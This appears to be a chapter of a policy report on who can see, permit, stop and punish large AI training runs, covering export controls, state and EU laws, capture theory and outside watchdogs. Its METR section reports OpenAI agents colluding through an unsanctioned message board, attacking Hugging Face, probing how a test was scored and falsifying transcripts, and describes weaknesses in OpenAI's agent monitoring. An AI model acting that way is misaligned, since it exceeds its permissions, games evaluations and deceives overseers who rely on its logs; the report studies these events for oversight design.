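A developer can rent chips through the cloud instead of buying them. The cloud provider knows who is paying and roughly how much computation they use, and it can cut a customer off within minutes, which is faster than any government can stop a training run.

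Large cloud providers are limited as a check because they are often AI developers themselves or have invested in one. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that Google has about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. When Google trains a model on its own chips, it is also the company with the power to cut off access.

Government power over rentals is less settled. BIS does not treat cloud services as exports, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), so it lacks clear authority over a Chinese company that rents restricted chips in another country. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS license remote access and penalise violations. It passed the House 369 to 22 in January 2026 but still needs the Senate's approval. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.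 The AI Overwatch Act also has language on remote access.

In the meantime, BIS regulates some compute rental indirectly. Since November 2026 it has required a licence for chips bound for data centres that rent large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China. The licence covers the chips, so BIS does not have to classify the rental as an export.

### Training above a compute threshold

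Export controls barely affect an American company that trains a model on chips in Texas. A 2023 order by President Biden required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The main laws with compute thresholds now come from the European Union, California and New York.

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The provider can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic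 risk if it considers the model equally capable.

The Act gave the Commission enforcement powers over these duties from 2 August 2026, though models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, order a provider to withdraw it from the European market, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It cannot license a training run in advance.

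California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. These developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

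New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, with the same compute and revenue thresholds. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law lets the state approve or refuse a training run.

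If each of Harrow Point's 50,000 chips can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the run uses 40% of that capacity, the site performs 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The run would pass the EU's threshold in about six days and the American states' threshold in about 58. After three months it would have used roughly 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. The developer would owe reports under all these laws if it met their other conditions, but none of them would let an official halt the run.

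Federal law could override the two American state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and told his advisers to draft a bill that would override many of them. The order can't repeal a state law by itself. Developers have to comply with SB 53 and prepare for the RAISE Act unless Congress or a court overrides those laws.

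### The map

The table below shows the powers in place in early December 2026, leaving out those that exist only in pending bills.

| Body | See | Permit | Stop | Punish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US export office (BIS) | Licence applications, exporters' records, some checks on users | Exports and re-exports of listed chips and tools, including many made abroad | Further shipments, but not chips already running | Fines, Entity List |
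| Dutch and Japanese governments | Licence applications | Exports of chipmaking equipment | Further exports | Penalties under national law |
| Taiwanese and South Korean governments | Licence applications | Sensitive chip exports | Further exports | Penalties under national law |
| Chinese government | Algorithm filings and security assessments | Chip imports, and many public AI services | Data centres and services in China | Penalties under national law |
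| Transit countries such as Malaysia | Shipments that need a permit | Onward export of some chips | Shipments on their territory | Penalties under national law |
| Planning authorities and electricity companies | Building plans and power demand | Construction and grid connection | Projects that lack approval or power | Penalties for breaking local conditions |
| European Commission | Model documents, notifications, evaluations | No power over training | Sale of a model in the EU | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
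| California | Safety frameworks, incident reports, risk summaries | None under SB 53 | None under SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York (from 2027) | Safety frameworks and incident reports | None under the RAISE Act | None under the RAISE Act | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Chip designers and fabricators | Orders and customers, some chip tracking | Whom they supply | Future supply and support | Loss of business |
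| Cloud providers | Customers and their computing use | Whom they rent to | Access to rented chips | Closed accounts |

The bodies that can detect a problem are mostly not the ones that can stop it. BIS may know where a shipment of chips went without knowing what the buyer is training. The Commission may learn that a model has crossed the threshold, but it can't withhold the chips. Unless these bodies share what they know, the one that finds a problem may be unable to stop it.

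### How polycentric is it?

Oversight is most polycentric within the United States and within the European Union. California, New York and the federal government have separate powers under one constitution, and courts settle their disputes. They also adjust to one another. New York rewrote its law to resemble California's, and California's SB 53 lets the state accept compliance with a suitable federal reporting rule in place of its own. In the EU, the Commission and national authorities work under the same treaties and the same court.

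But the American part of this system is weak. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a day's delay at a 100-megawatt data centre costs about $1.5 million, more than California's maximum penalty for a single violation. Publicity and repeated penalties could hurt a developer more than a single fine, and the EU's fines are much larger. Still, fining a company after a violation is a poor substitute for being able to refuse it permission.

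The United States has the most control over the supply of advanced chips. The Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea each have a check of their own because they can withhold something essential. They can block sales that the United States would allow, but they have much less freedom to approve sales it opposes. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on common lists of sensitive goods to control, but each member decides how to apply them, and China isn't a member.

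Other countries might become independent centres. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that South Korea, Singapore and India could gain influence by certifying AI systems and mediating between powers that don't trust each other. But a country that needs American chips may struggle to be a neutral judge. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added Singapore and four other countries to the list of those to which advanced chip exports need a licence, because the chips might end up elsewhere.

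Oversight between the United States and China is only fragmented. The two governments are independent and respond to each other, but no general rules bind them. In October 2025 China announced controls that would apply to some foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths or produced with Chinese technology, much as the American rule applies to foreign-made chips. It suspended them for a year in the same truce that led BIS to suspend its affiliates rule. This was mutual adjustment of a kind, but it was temporary and came from bargaining over threats.

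The United States and China also have no court that both accept. China complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about American chip controls in 2022, and the United States replied that the WTO can't review questions of national security. The WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear cases since 2019.

The most important gap in oversight may be inside the United States. The country hosted around 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and export licences do little to govern how American developers use it. If a developer trains a model on its own chips in Texas, the overseers in the table are mostly limited to asking for reports, fining the developer afterwards or keeping the finished model out of Europe.

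## Why might several overseers be harder to capture than one?

A government that wants to close the gaps in compute oversight could strengthen one agency or set up several. The argument for several agencies begins with why industries so often capture a single regulator.

### How an industry wins

George Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and shape it for their own benefit. (He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the essay that people now associate with it, as Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out.)

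One of Stigler's examples was the quotas that limited oil imports into the United States. They cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, and he thought voters would have rejected them in a direct and informed vote. But the cost came to roughly $25 per American, too little to justify the effort of studying the quotas and fighting them. Each refiner had far more at stake, so the refiners organised. A legislator who refused them could expect to gain little support from voters and to face a well-funded opponent at the next election.

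Stigler thought industries would usually prefer protection from new rivals to cash subsidies, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not approved a new trunk line since its creation in 1938. By the same logic, a leading AI developer might prefer a licence that few rivals could afford to a grant that any start-up could claim.

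He thought a commission would change only if its political support changed and its members' rewards no longer depended on serving the industry, so he saw no point in preaching to regulators about their duty. By the same reasoning, a second overseer of compute adds little if the same politicians appoint it and the same firms can reward its staff.

A critique that ProMarket published for the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's essay denies that industries generally acquire regulation, and puts more weight on what regulators believe a rule will do and whose information they trust. Stigler's theory implies that we should watch who can reward a compute overseer. But if the critique is right, a developer may be able to capture an overseer without rewarding anyone, by supplying most of the facts it relies on.

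### Splitting what an inspector can sell

Stigler described industries buying favours from a political party. In *Politics, transaction costs, and the design of regulatory institutions*, Estache and Martimort instead treat government as many bodies, each with its own constituency and tools. These bodies might be arranged so that each has less to offer an industry.

An inspector who discovers something damaging can take a bribe to keep quiet. The government can compete by paying at least as much for an honest report, but this gets expensive. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows in a formal model that splitting the monitoring among several regulators can reduce the problem. The regulators in the model are not benevolent, so the result doesn't depend on finding better people.

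In an invented example, the developer at Harrow Point has hidden some chips and skipped a safety test. The fine for one violation is $6 million, and a second adds $4 million. An inspector who sees all the records knows about both and can ask for up to $10 million to keep quiet.

If one inspector has the chip records and another has the test records, the chip inspector doesn't know whether the other will report anything. Silence about the chips saves the developer $6 million if the skipped test stays secret, but only $4 million if it is reported. To be sure of a deal, the chip inspector can't ask for more than $4 million, and the test inspector is in the same position. Together they can ask for $8 million instead of $10 million, so the government can keep them both honest for less.

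Laffont and Martimort's result assumes that regulators want to be sure of a deal, so they make only offers that the firm would accept whatever its circumstances. An inspector willing to risk refusal might ask for $6 million. The inspectors must also keep their knowledge separate. If they share it before approaching the developer, they can bargain as one inspector, and the government gains nothing from having several.

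This conflicts with polycentric governance, in which overseers are supposed to learn from one another. Having each inspector file a sealed report before reading the other's could ease the conflict.

Overseers can also divide the work by time. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, found that separating those who monitor a firm before an accident from those who monitor it afterwards helps prevent capture. For compute, the office that approves a training run would not investigate any harm the model later causes. A simpler reason for this rule is that the office would otherwise be investigating its own approval.

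Giving each market its own regulator may also help. *The regulation of interdependent markets* models firms whose markets affect each other, as the chip and cloud computing markets do. When one regulator covers both markets, each firm's lobbying harms the other firm. Separate regulators remove that harm and make capture less of a problem.

### Backup overseers and what they share

Political scientists came to the question from engineering. Martin Landau opened a 1969 article on duplication in government with an emergency landing he had experienced. The rudder had malfunctioned, but the pilot used other features of the aircraft to compensate. Landau thought public agencies needed backups too, and that reformers who merged every pair of similar offices were removing them. He argued that the probability of failure falls exponentially as backups are added, in a passage that Acquisition Talk's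 *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes.

The Harrow Point arithmetic extends to any number of bodies. If any one honest body can raise the alarm about a dangerous training run, and a captor has an independent probability *p* of winning over each of *n* bodies, the captor silences all of them with probability *p*ⁿ. When *p* is 0.2, the captor captures all four of four bodies with probability 0.0016, or one time in 625.

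The Harrow Point figures covered two extremes, overseers that fall independently and overseers that always fall together. Real ones would probably lie somewhere between. If a shared cause wins over every body at once with probability *c*, the chance that nobody raises the alarm becomes

*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ

With *c* at 0.05, four bodies fail with a probability of about 0.05, some thirty times the earlier figure.

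| Number of bodies | All fail, no shared cause | All fail, with a 5% shared cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 5.2% |
| 8 | 0.0003% | 5.0% |

The second and third bodies still reduce the risk a good deal. After that, nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, so going from four bodies to eight barely changes it. Halving the probability of the shared cause would lower the risk with four bodies to 2.7%.

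Engineers have learned from accidents that backups can fail together. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes a British Airways 747 that lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean in 1982 because it had flown through volcanic ash. The industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. In another case, all three engines of a Lockheed jet failed because the same maintenance staff had left the same seals off each one.

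Compute overseers would have several things in common, most obviously their sources of expertise, since many of the people who understand frontier training work for a few developers and chip companies. If every overseer asks those firms what is technically feasible, a misleading answer would reach all of them. Something close to this happened in the dispute over whether chip tracking is feasible.

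Staffing can also weaken the overseers' independence from one another, because an inspector who hopes to work for a developer one day has the same reason to be lenient in any of the four bodies. Funding can do the same if they all depend on a levy on the developers or on grants from one ministry. Where the evidence about a data centre is classified, the government that grants security clearances decides who may see it, and could keep the evidence from several formally independent bodies by refusing to clear their experts. Overseers that all use location data from one company's tracking software have a single source between them.

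Engineers try to keep backups from failing together by designing them to use different inputs. Downer gives the example of aircraft that measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite positioning. Similarly, one compute overseer could count chips, a second could read the electricity meter and a third could check the cloud provider's bills. A cheating developer would then have to falsify three kinds of record. Downer reviews experiments suggesting that backups with different designs are safer than identical ones, but less safe than fully independent ones would be.

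The remaining dependence is hard to measure even among machines, and much harder among regulators. Nobody knows whether the probability of the shared cause in compute is 1%, 5% or 30%. But we can check whether four overseers rely on the same experts, funders and data. If they do, four clean reports are much weaker evidence than they seem.

Adding overseers also creates new risks. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine, where each engine fails on one flight in ten and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane. The chance of disaster per flight is about 2.8% with two engines and about 3.9% with four, because the added risk of an explosion outweighs the added protection against losing every engine. Similarly, each body with access to a developer's model or security plans is one more place from which a spy could steal them.

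### Honest overseers who leave it to each other

An honest overseer can still fail to do the work. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models a politician who decides how many agencies to assign to a task, knowing that the agencies have their own aims and choose how hard to work. Extra agencies can help her when their aims differ from hers. They help less if even one agency wants roughly what she wants, and they can be unnecessary if she can end an agency's jurisdiction. Several agencies may also achieve less than one, because each relies on the others to make the effort.

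Game theorists call this last problem the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose inspecting a data centre costs $1 million, and every overseer loses $10 million in budget and reputation if nobody inspects. A lone overseer always inspects. Two identical overseers that decide separately will each skip the inspection 10% of the time, since a 10% risk of losing $10 million costs the same as inspecting. The chance that nobody inspects is then 1%. It rises to 3.2% with three overseers, who each skip 32% of the time, and to 4.6% with four. In this example, adding overseers makes inspection less reliable even though none of them has been captured.

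Adding overseers doesn't always have this effect, and *Redundancy and Reliability* identifies when it does. Adding monitors always makes each one relax somewhat. If relaxing a little relieves most of the burden, the monitors stop there and the system stays reliable. Otherwise, they keep relaxing until the larger group misses more than the smaller one did.

Shared information can strengthen the temptation to leave oversight to others. Gailmard's *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* models several legislative overseers of one agency and assumes that whatever one learns leaks to the rest. At some levels of audit cost, they do less oversight than would serve their joint interests, because each can wait for another to pay for it. This is another argument for sealed reports. A rule naming the body responsible for each inspection would also help, because that body could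 no longer assume that another had done it.

### What capture costs under "any" and "all"

One honest overseer is enough to raise an alarm. The power to stop a training run can also be given to each overseer separately, so that anyone who wants to keep the run going must capture all of them. If stopping the run instead requires every overseer to agree, they need to capture only one.

Suppose four bodies share the power to stop a run. Winning over the first would cost a captor $2 million, and the others $5 million, $8 million and $15 million, for a total of $30 million. These prices are invented, and cover lobbying, job offers and threats as well as bribes.

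| Rule | Developer wants a dangerous run left alone | Rival wants a harmless run stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one body can stop the run | $30 million | $2 million |
| All four must agree to stop it | $2 million | $30 million |

As with the permissions at Harrow Point, changing the rule helps one captor and hinders the other. The gap widens when some bodies are easier to capture than others, because a captor that needs only one can pick the easiest. The rival needs only one under the "any" rule, and the developer needs only one under the "all" rule, since a single refusal protects the run. Quorum rules fall between the two.

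The weakest body therefore matters more than its size suggests. Under the "any" rule, adding a small, underfunded inspectorate that costs $1 million to win over raises the developer's bill slightly, from $30 million to $31 million, but halves the rival's. Under the "all" rule, it halves the developer's bill. Adding a weak overseer to make oversight more inclusive therefore makes one kind of capture cheaper under either rule.

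Neither rule is right for everything. The "any" rule is better where missing a dangerous run would be much worse than delaying a safe one. But a stopping power that any body can use invites abuse, and the overseers of compute include governments with an interest in slowing one another's industries. Limiting how long a single body can stop a run would reduce the damage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a two-day pause at a 100-megawatt data centre would cost only about $3 million, so capturing a body that could impose no more than that would achieve very little. The overseers would then need a different rule for longer stops, and the "all" rule would again let the developer protect itself by winning over whichever body was easiest to capture.

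By the same estimate, a developer trying to avoid a year's delay could pay all four prices, $30 million in total, for about a twentieth of what the delay would cost. Having four bodies deters captors who value success at more than the lowest price but less than the total. A captor with more at stake will pay the total, unless it can't win over one of the bodies at any price.

### Can rich firms lobby everywhere?

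Critics of divided authority object that a rich firm doesn't have to start afresh with each body, as adding up the four prices assumes. It can hire one team of lawyers and engineers, commission one set of studies and take them to every hearing. If preparing the campaign costs $10 million and taking it to each body costs another $1 million, the total is $11 million for one body and $14 million for four. A charity with $3 million can't afford to campaign at even one. Similarly, Stigler thought that the cost of winning legislation probably rises more slowly than an industry's size, and that the smallest industries are effectively shut out unless they have some special advantage.

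Early evidence from AI policy supports part of the objection. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how the industry gains influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, thirteen advocacy, ten influence over academic research, and nine information management. These are experts' impressions and don't measure how often the industry got its way. Still, most of these channels don't depend on any particular agency. A company that shapes the research literature influences every overseer that reads it, so this kind of influence is a shared cause in the earlier arithmetic.

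The industry has since shown that it can fund political activity in several places at once, though not that this activity succeeds. In August 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others had committed more than $100 million to Leading the Future, a network of political groups active in state and federal politics.

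An industry can lobby every regulator without winning everywhere, as Stigler's own data show. In the early twentieth century, American railroads tried to hold back a new competitor, the long-distance truck, partly through state regulation. By the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck a payload of 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

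But the limits varied widely from state to state. Stigler found that they were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where rail hauls were longer (so trucks competed less with rail) and where the roads were better. Those factors explained about half of the variation for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel ones. These correlations don't prove who persuaded whom, and Stigler noted that good roads might be a result of trucking's importance. Still, they fit the idea that a rich industry could lobby in every state but got less of what it wanted where an organised group had something to lose.

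The objection is strongest where the overseers all hear from the same side. If at least one answers to people with a strong interest in stopping a dangerous run, the "any" rule gives those people an advantage that money doesn't easily offset, because they need to convince only one overseer while the developer has to win over all of them. Under the "all" rule that advantage disappears, because a small group has to convince every overseer.

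Finding such people is harder for compute than it was for trucks. People who live beside a data centre and hate its noise are much like the farmers, because they are few, close together and directly affected. The people a dangerous model might harm are more like the consumers who paid for the oil quotas. They are numerous and scattered, and few have a reason to read an inspection report.

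## What can industry bodies and civil society check?

A government could choose an outside group, show it the regulator's files and let it act on what it finds, which would give the group a reason to read inspection reports. The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed this in *Tripartism* (1991), named for the group's role as a third player alongside the regulator and the firm.

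### A third player

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) start from the dilemma that long relationships between inspectors and firms encourage both cooperation and corruption. An inspector who deals with the same firm for years learns which technical breaches don't matter and can overlook them. In return, the firm may fix problems the rules don't cover. But each side can also gradually test, at little risk, whether the other will keep a corrupt bargain. Rotating inspectors or narrowing their discretion makes both cooperation and corruption harder.

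In a game devised by the political scientist John Scholz, a firm decides whether to cut pollution in good faith and an agency decides how strictly to enforce the rules.

| | Flexible agency | Strict agency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperative firm | 100 tons removed, firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed, firm pays $4 million |
| Evasive firm | 50 tons removed, firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed, firm pays $3 million |

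If a firm and an agency meet only once, the firm does better by evading the rules and the agency by enforcing them strictly, though both would be better off cooperating. If they meet repeatedly, the agency can be flexible while the firm cooperates and strict when it doesn't. This gives the firm a reason to cooperate if it cares about the future.

Capture removes that threat. Ayres and Braithwaite represent it by a weight, α, that the agency puts on the firm's interests, leaving 1 − α for the public's. Suppose $1 million saved by the firm counts the same as 25 tons of pollution removed, so that each side's payoffs run from 50 to 125. Strict treatment of an evasive firm is then worth 75 to both sides, and so 75 to the agency. Flexible treatment is worth 50 to the public and 125 to the firm, which the agency values at

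50(1 − α) + 125α = 50 + 75α

This passes 75 once α is above one third. Above that level, the agency prefers to leave an evasive firm alone, so the firm can evade safely. Friendly inspectors can cause this without a bribe by giving the firm's costs too much weight.

Ayres and Braithwaite think some sympathy is useful because it can stop an agency from imposing ever more demands on a firm that is already cooperating. In Scholz's figures, that benefit also begins at one third, so the agency can't get the benefit without the harm.

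Their remedy gives a public-interest group three rights: to see everything the regulator sees, to join negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and to sue or prosecute as the regulator can. The group can then punish the firm directly or expose a regulator that let the firm off. Their simplest example is a union safety representative who accompanies the government inspector, attends the closing meeting, receives the report and can go to court if the inspector does nothing. Most Australian states had moved in this direction when they wrote.

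Outside groups deter corrupt deals between developers and inspectors much more effectively if they can sue. At Harrow Point, hidden chips and a skipped safety test would cost the developer $10 million in fines. Suppose the inspector agrees to bury the evidence, an outside group has a probability *q* of exposing the deal, and exposure would end the inspector's career, worth $5 million. If the group can only publicise the deal, and the regulator still fines nobody, the developer and the inspector together expect to gain 10 − 5*q* million dollars, which is positive even if exposure is certain. If the group can also win the fines in court, their expected gain falls to 10 − 15*q* million dollars, and the deal is unprofitable once *q* is above two-thirds.

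A developer could try to buy off the group too. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that this has happened to some public interest groups. Adding another guard to watch the group would create the same problem, since someone would have to watch that guard. They instead borrow an idea from economics, that a single seller may keep prices low because a competitor could easily enter the market. Likewise, rival groups should be able to see the same files, accuse the current group of being too lenient and take its seat.

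*Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects that the scheme underrates how subtly interest groups influence policy. Seifter argues in the *UCLA Law Review* that participation through such groups has the value claimed for it only if they represent a membership, or at least disclose whom they represent.

Competition for the seat would be especially weak in compute. Few groups employ people who can interpret training logs, and a government would hesitate to show a frontier developer's security plans to every group that wanted to compete. But the seat could go to a customer instead of a campaign group. Ayres and Braithwaite would let car-rental firms defend the quality of cars, because these firms buy so many. Insurers or hospitals that depend on AI systems might do the same for compute, because they have their own money and a reason to care about failures.

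Ayres and Braithwaite call their case "purely theoretical". In *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite later argued more strongly that money will capture and corrupt regulation unless a third party takes part. No third party seems to have such a role in compute oversight today. Outsiders rely on public evidence and on what companies agree to show them.

### Counting fans from space

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* presents an open database that the research group built because the true capacity of large data centres was hidden from the public and policymakers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how it makes the estimates. Researchers find a site through news stories, company announcements or satellite images, and then count the cooling units and their fans. Computers turn the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power they can draw.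 Epoch combines this with its records of which chips each company owns:

number of chips = computing power supply ÷ (power per chip × overhead)

The overhead accounts for everything else in the servers and the network. Local permits provide a check, since most data centres need one to run diesel generators, which pollute the air. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and first estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

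Epoch expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. If Harrow Point's 50,000 chips used a kilowatt each, and overhead multiplied that by 1.74, the site would need about 87 megawatts. With Epoch's margin of error, an estimate of 87 megawatts would be consistent with about 36,000 to 70,000 chips. That would expose an operator who admitted to only 20,000 chips, but not one who had hidden 10,000.

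Epoch might also miss Harrow Point, because sites below 100 megawatts attract less attention. It estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. It often can't tell who is renting a site, and satellite images don't show what a model is learning.

The great advantage of this method is that it requires nobody's consent. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page lists a November 2026 report on Huawei's site at Horinger, in China, where American inspectors would be unlikely to gain access. Publication also lets others check the work. Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* contrasts Epoch's public method with the model of SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells its estimates to companies, though it notes that Epoch doesn't explain in detail how to read the images.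 But Epoch's estimates depend on other people's data, so a government could make them much worse by sealing permit files or restricting satellite images.

### METR inside OpenAI

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, needs companies to give it access. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI took at least a week from the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

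OpenAI invited METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the seven questions they would answer. They could not examine OpenAI's response to the incident or a later break-in to its infrastructure by agents. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

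OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the terms. METR kept some protection through a statement at the front about whether OpenAI had removed anything important without the report disclosing it. According to the statement, OpenAI had not.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents' activity seemed aimed more at learning how the test was scored than at stealing its answers. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents. Reading logs may therefore be an unreliable way to oversee compute, since the systems under investigation may have altered them.

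Commenters on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation* thought the scope was far too narrow. They also complained that the investigators couldn't query the main model involved and had to use other OpenAI models to read the transcripts, including one that had played a minor part in the incident. One commenter denied that the report was independent and wanted access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. The criticism of the investigation's terms is fair, but it doesn't show that the findings are false. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, and the report is unflattering to the company. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that METR and Redwood's 91-page report came out on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report.

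The October report dealt with prevention. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, tested the system OpenAI uses to watch its own agents for unintended behaviour. One researcher came from METR and the other from Redwood. For three weeks they could read internal code and documents and interview about a dozen staff, and they gave OpenAI a 61-page private report. Constantin (2026), in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*, adds that they had an escort and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

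They estimated that between 75% and 94% of the agent activity of OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring. When they began, the monitoring system didn't cover reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. They also found several weaknesses that an agent could have exploited. OpenAI withheld the details of one, which is reasonable because publishing them could help a future agent exploit it.

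Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR had not evaluated the fixes. OpenAI explained in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it has also extended its monitoring to every reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

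So outsiders with no legal power got a developer to improve its safeguards. But OpenAI wanted to solve this problem, because agents that escape its monitoring threaten OpenAI too. METR's access gives little indication of what would happen if an outsider concluded that a profitable training run should stop.

OpenAI also decides what to disclose between such visits. In September 2026, it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of worrying behaviour, under a scheme it calls voluntary.

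### What companies know about one another

The best-known industry body is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This could help a great deal when a weakness in one company's model also exists in another's. But like the inspectorate whose members could replace its director, the forum depends on its members, who fund it and choose what to tell it. It also has no power to inspect a data centre or stop a training run.

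Chip and cloud companies have much better information, though they collect it for business reasons. A chip designer knows who placed an order and where the chips first went, but resellers can hide the final user. The designer may learn more when a customer asks for repairs or software updates. A cloud company can see patterns of network traffic and power use that may suggest whether a customer is training a model or serving one to users.

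A cloud company can learn a good deal from a customer's bill alone. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips, each able to do 10¹⁵ operations a second, for 30 days and uses 40% of their capacity. The total is about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the EU's compute threshold. The cloud company could calculate this without opening the customer's files, while the European Commission would normally wait for the developer to notify it. A customer could defeat the calculation by splitting the work among several cloud companies, unless they compared records. Such comparisons would need careful rules because the records would also show each company how much business its competitors were doing.

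| Body | See | Permit or stop | Punish | Depends on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | Buildings, power and rough chip numbers | No power | Publicity | Satellite images and public records |
| METR and Redwood | Code, logs and staff that a developer makes available | No power | Publicity, after redaction | The developer's invitation |
| Frontier Model Forum | What members share | No power | Little beyond exclusion | Members' money and goodwill |
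| Chip and cloud companies | Orders, customers and some use | Can refuse or cut off customers | Loss of business | Their commercial interests |
| A group with the three tripartite rights | The regulator's files | A voice in negotiations, and court orders | Lawsuits | A law that grants the rights |

Epoch can estimate how many chips a building holds, and METR can see what some of a developer's agents are doing, but neither can tell which agents run on which chips. A cloud company often could, but it has little reason to tell the public.

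### How to capture a watchdog

Money is the obvious way for a company to capture an overseer. METR's refusal of payment helps, and free use of a model is a poor bribe because METR can't spend it on anything else. Access is harder to replace than money. Wijk and colleagues say they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but a company can still influence a report because it can refuse the next visit.

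The same few organisations also do much of this work. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. This lets METR compare the companies, but if it became too cautious about offending them, checks on all four would weaken.

Confidentiality agreements can hide the other routes. In January 2025, Epoch acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for Epoch's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, and that the contract had barred Epoch from saying so until around the launch of OpenAI's o3 model. The benchmark had nothing to do with data centres, but the secrecy kept readers from taking OpenAI's funding into account when they judged Epoch's work. Employees who left OpenAI also risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped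 this practice in 2024, after press reports.

People also move between watchdogs and the industry. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and a co-founder of Epoch left to start Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. Experience inside a company makes investigators better, so banning such moves would weaken the watchdogs. Requiring investigators to wait before joining a company they have just examined would do less harm.

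### Rights that would give outsiders force

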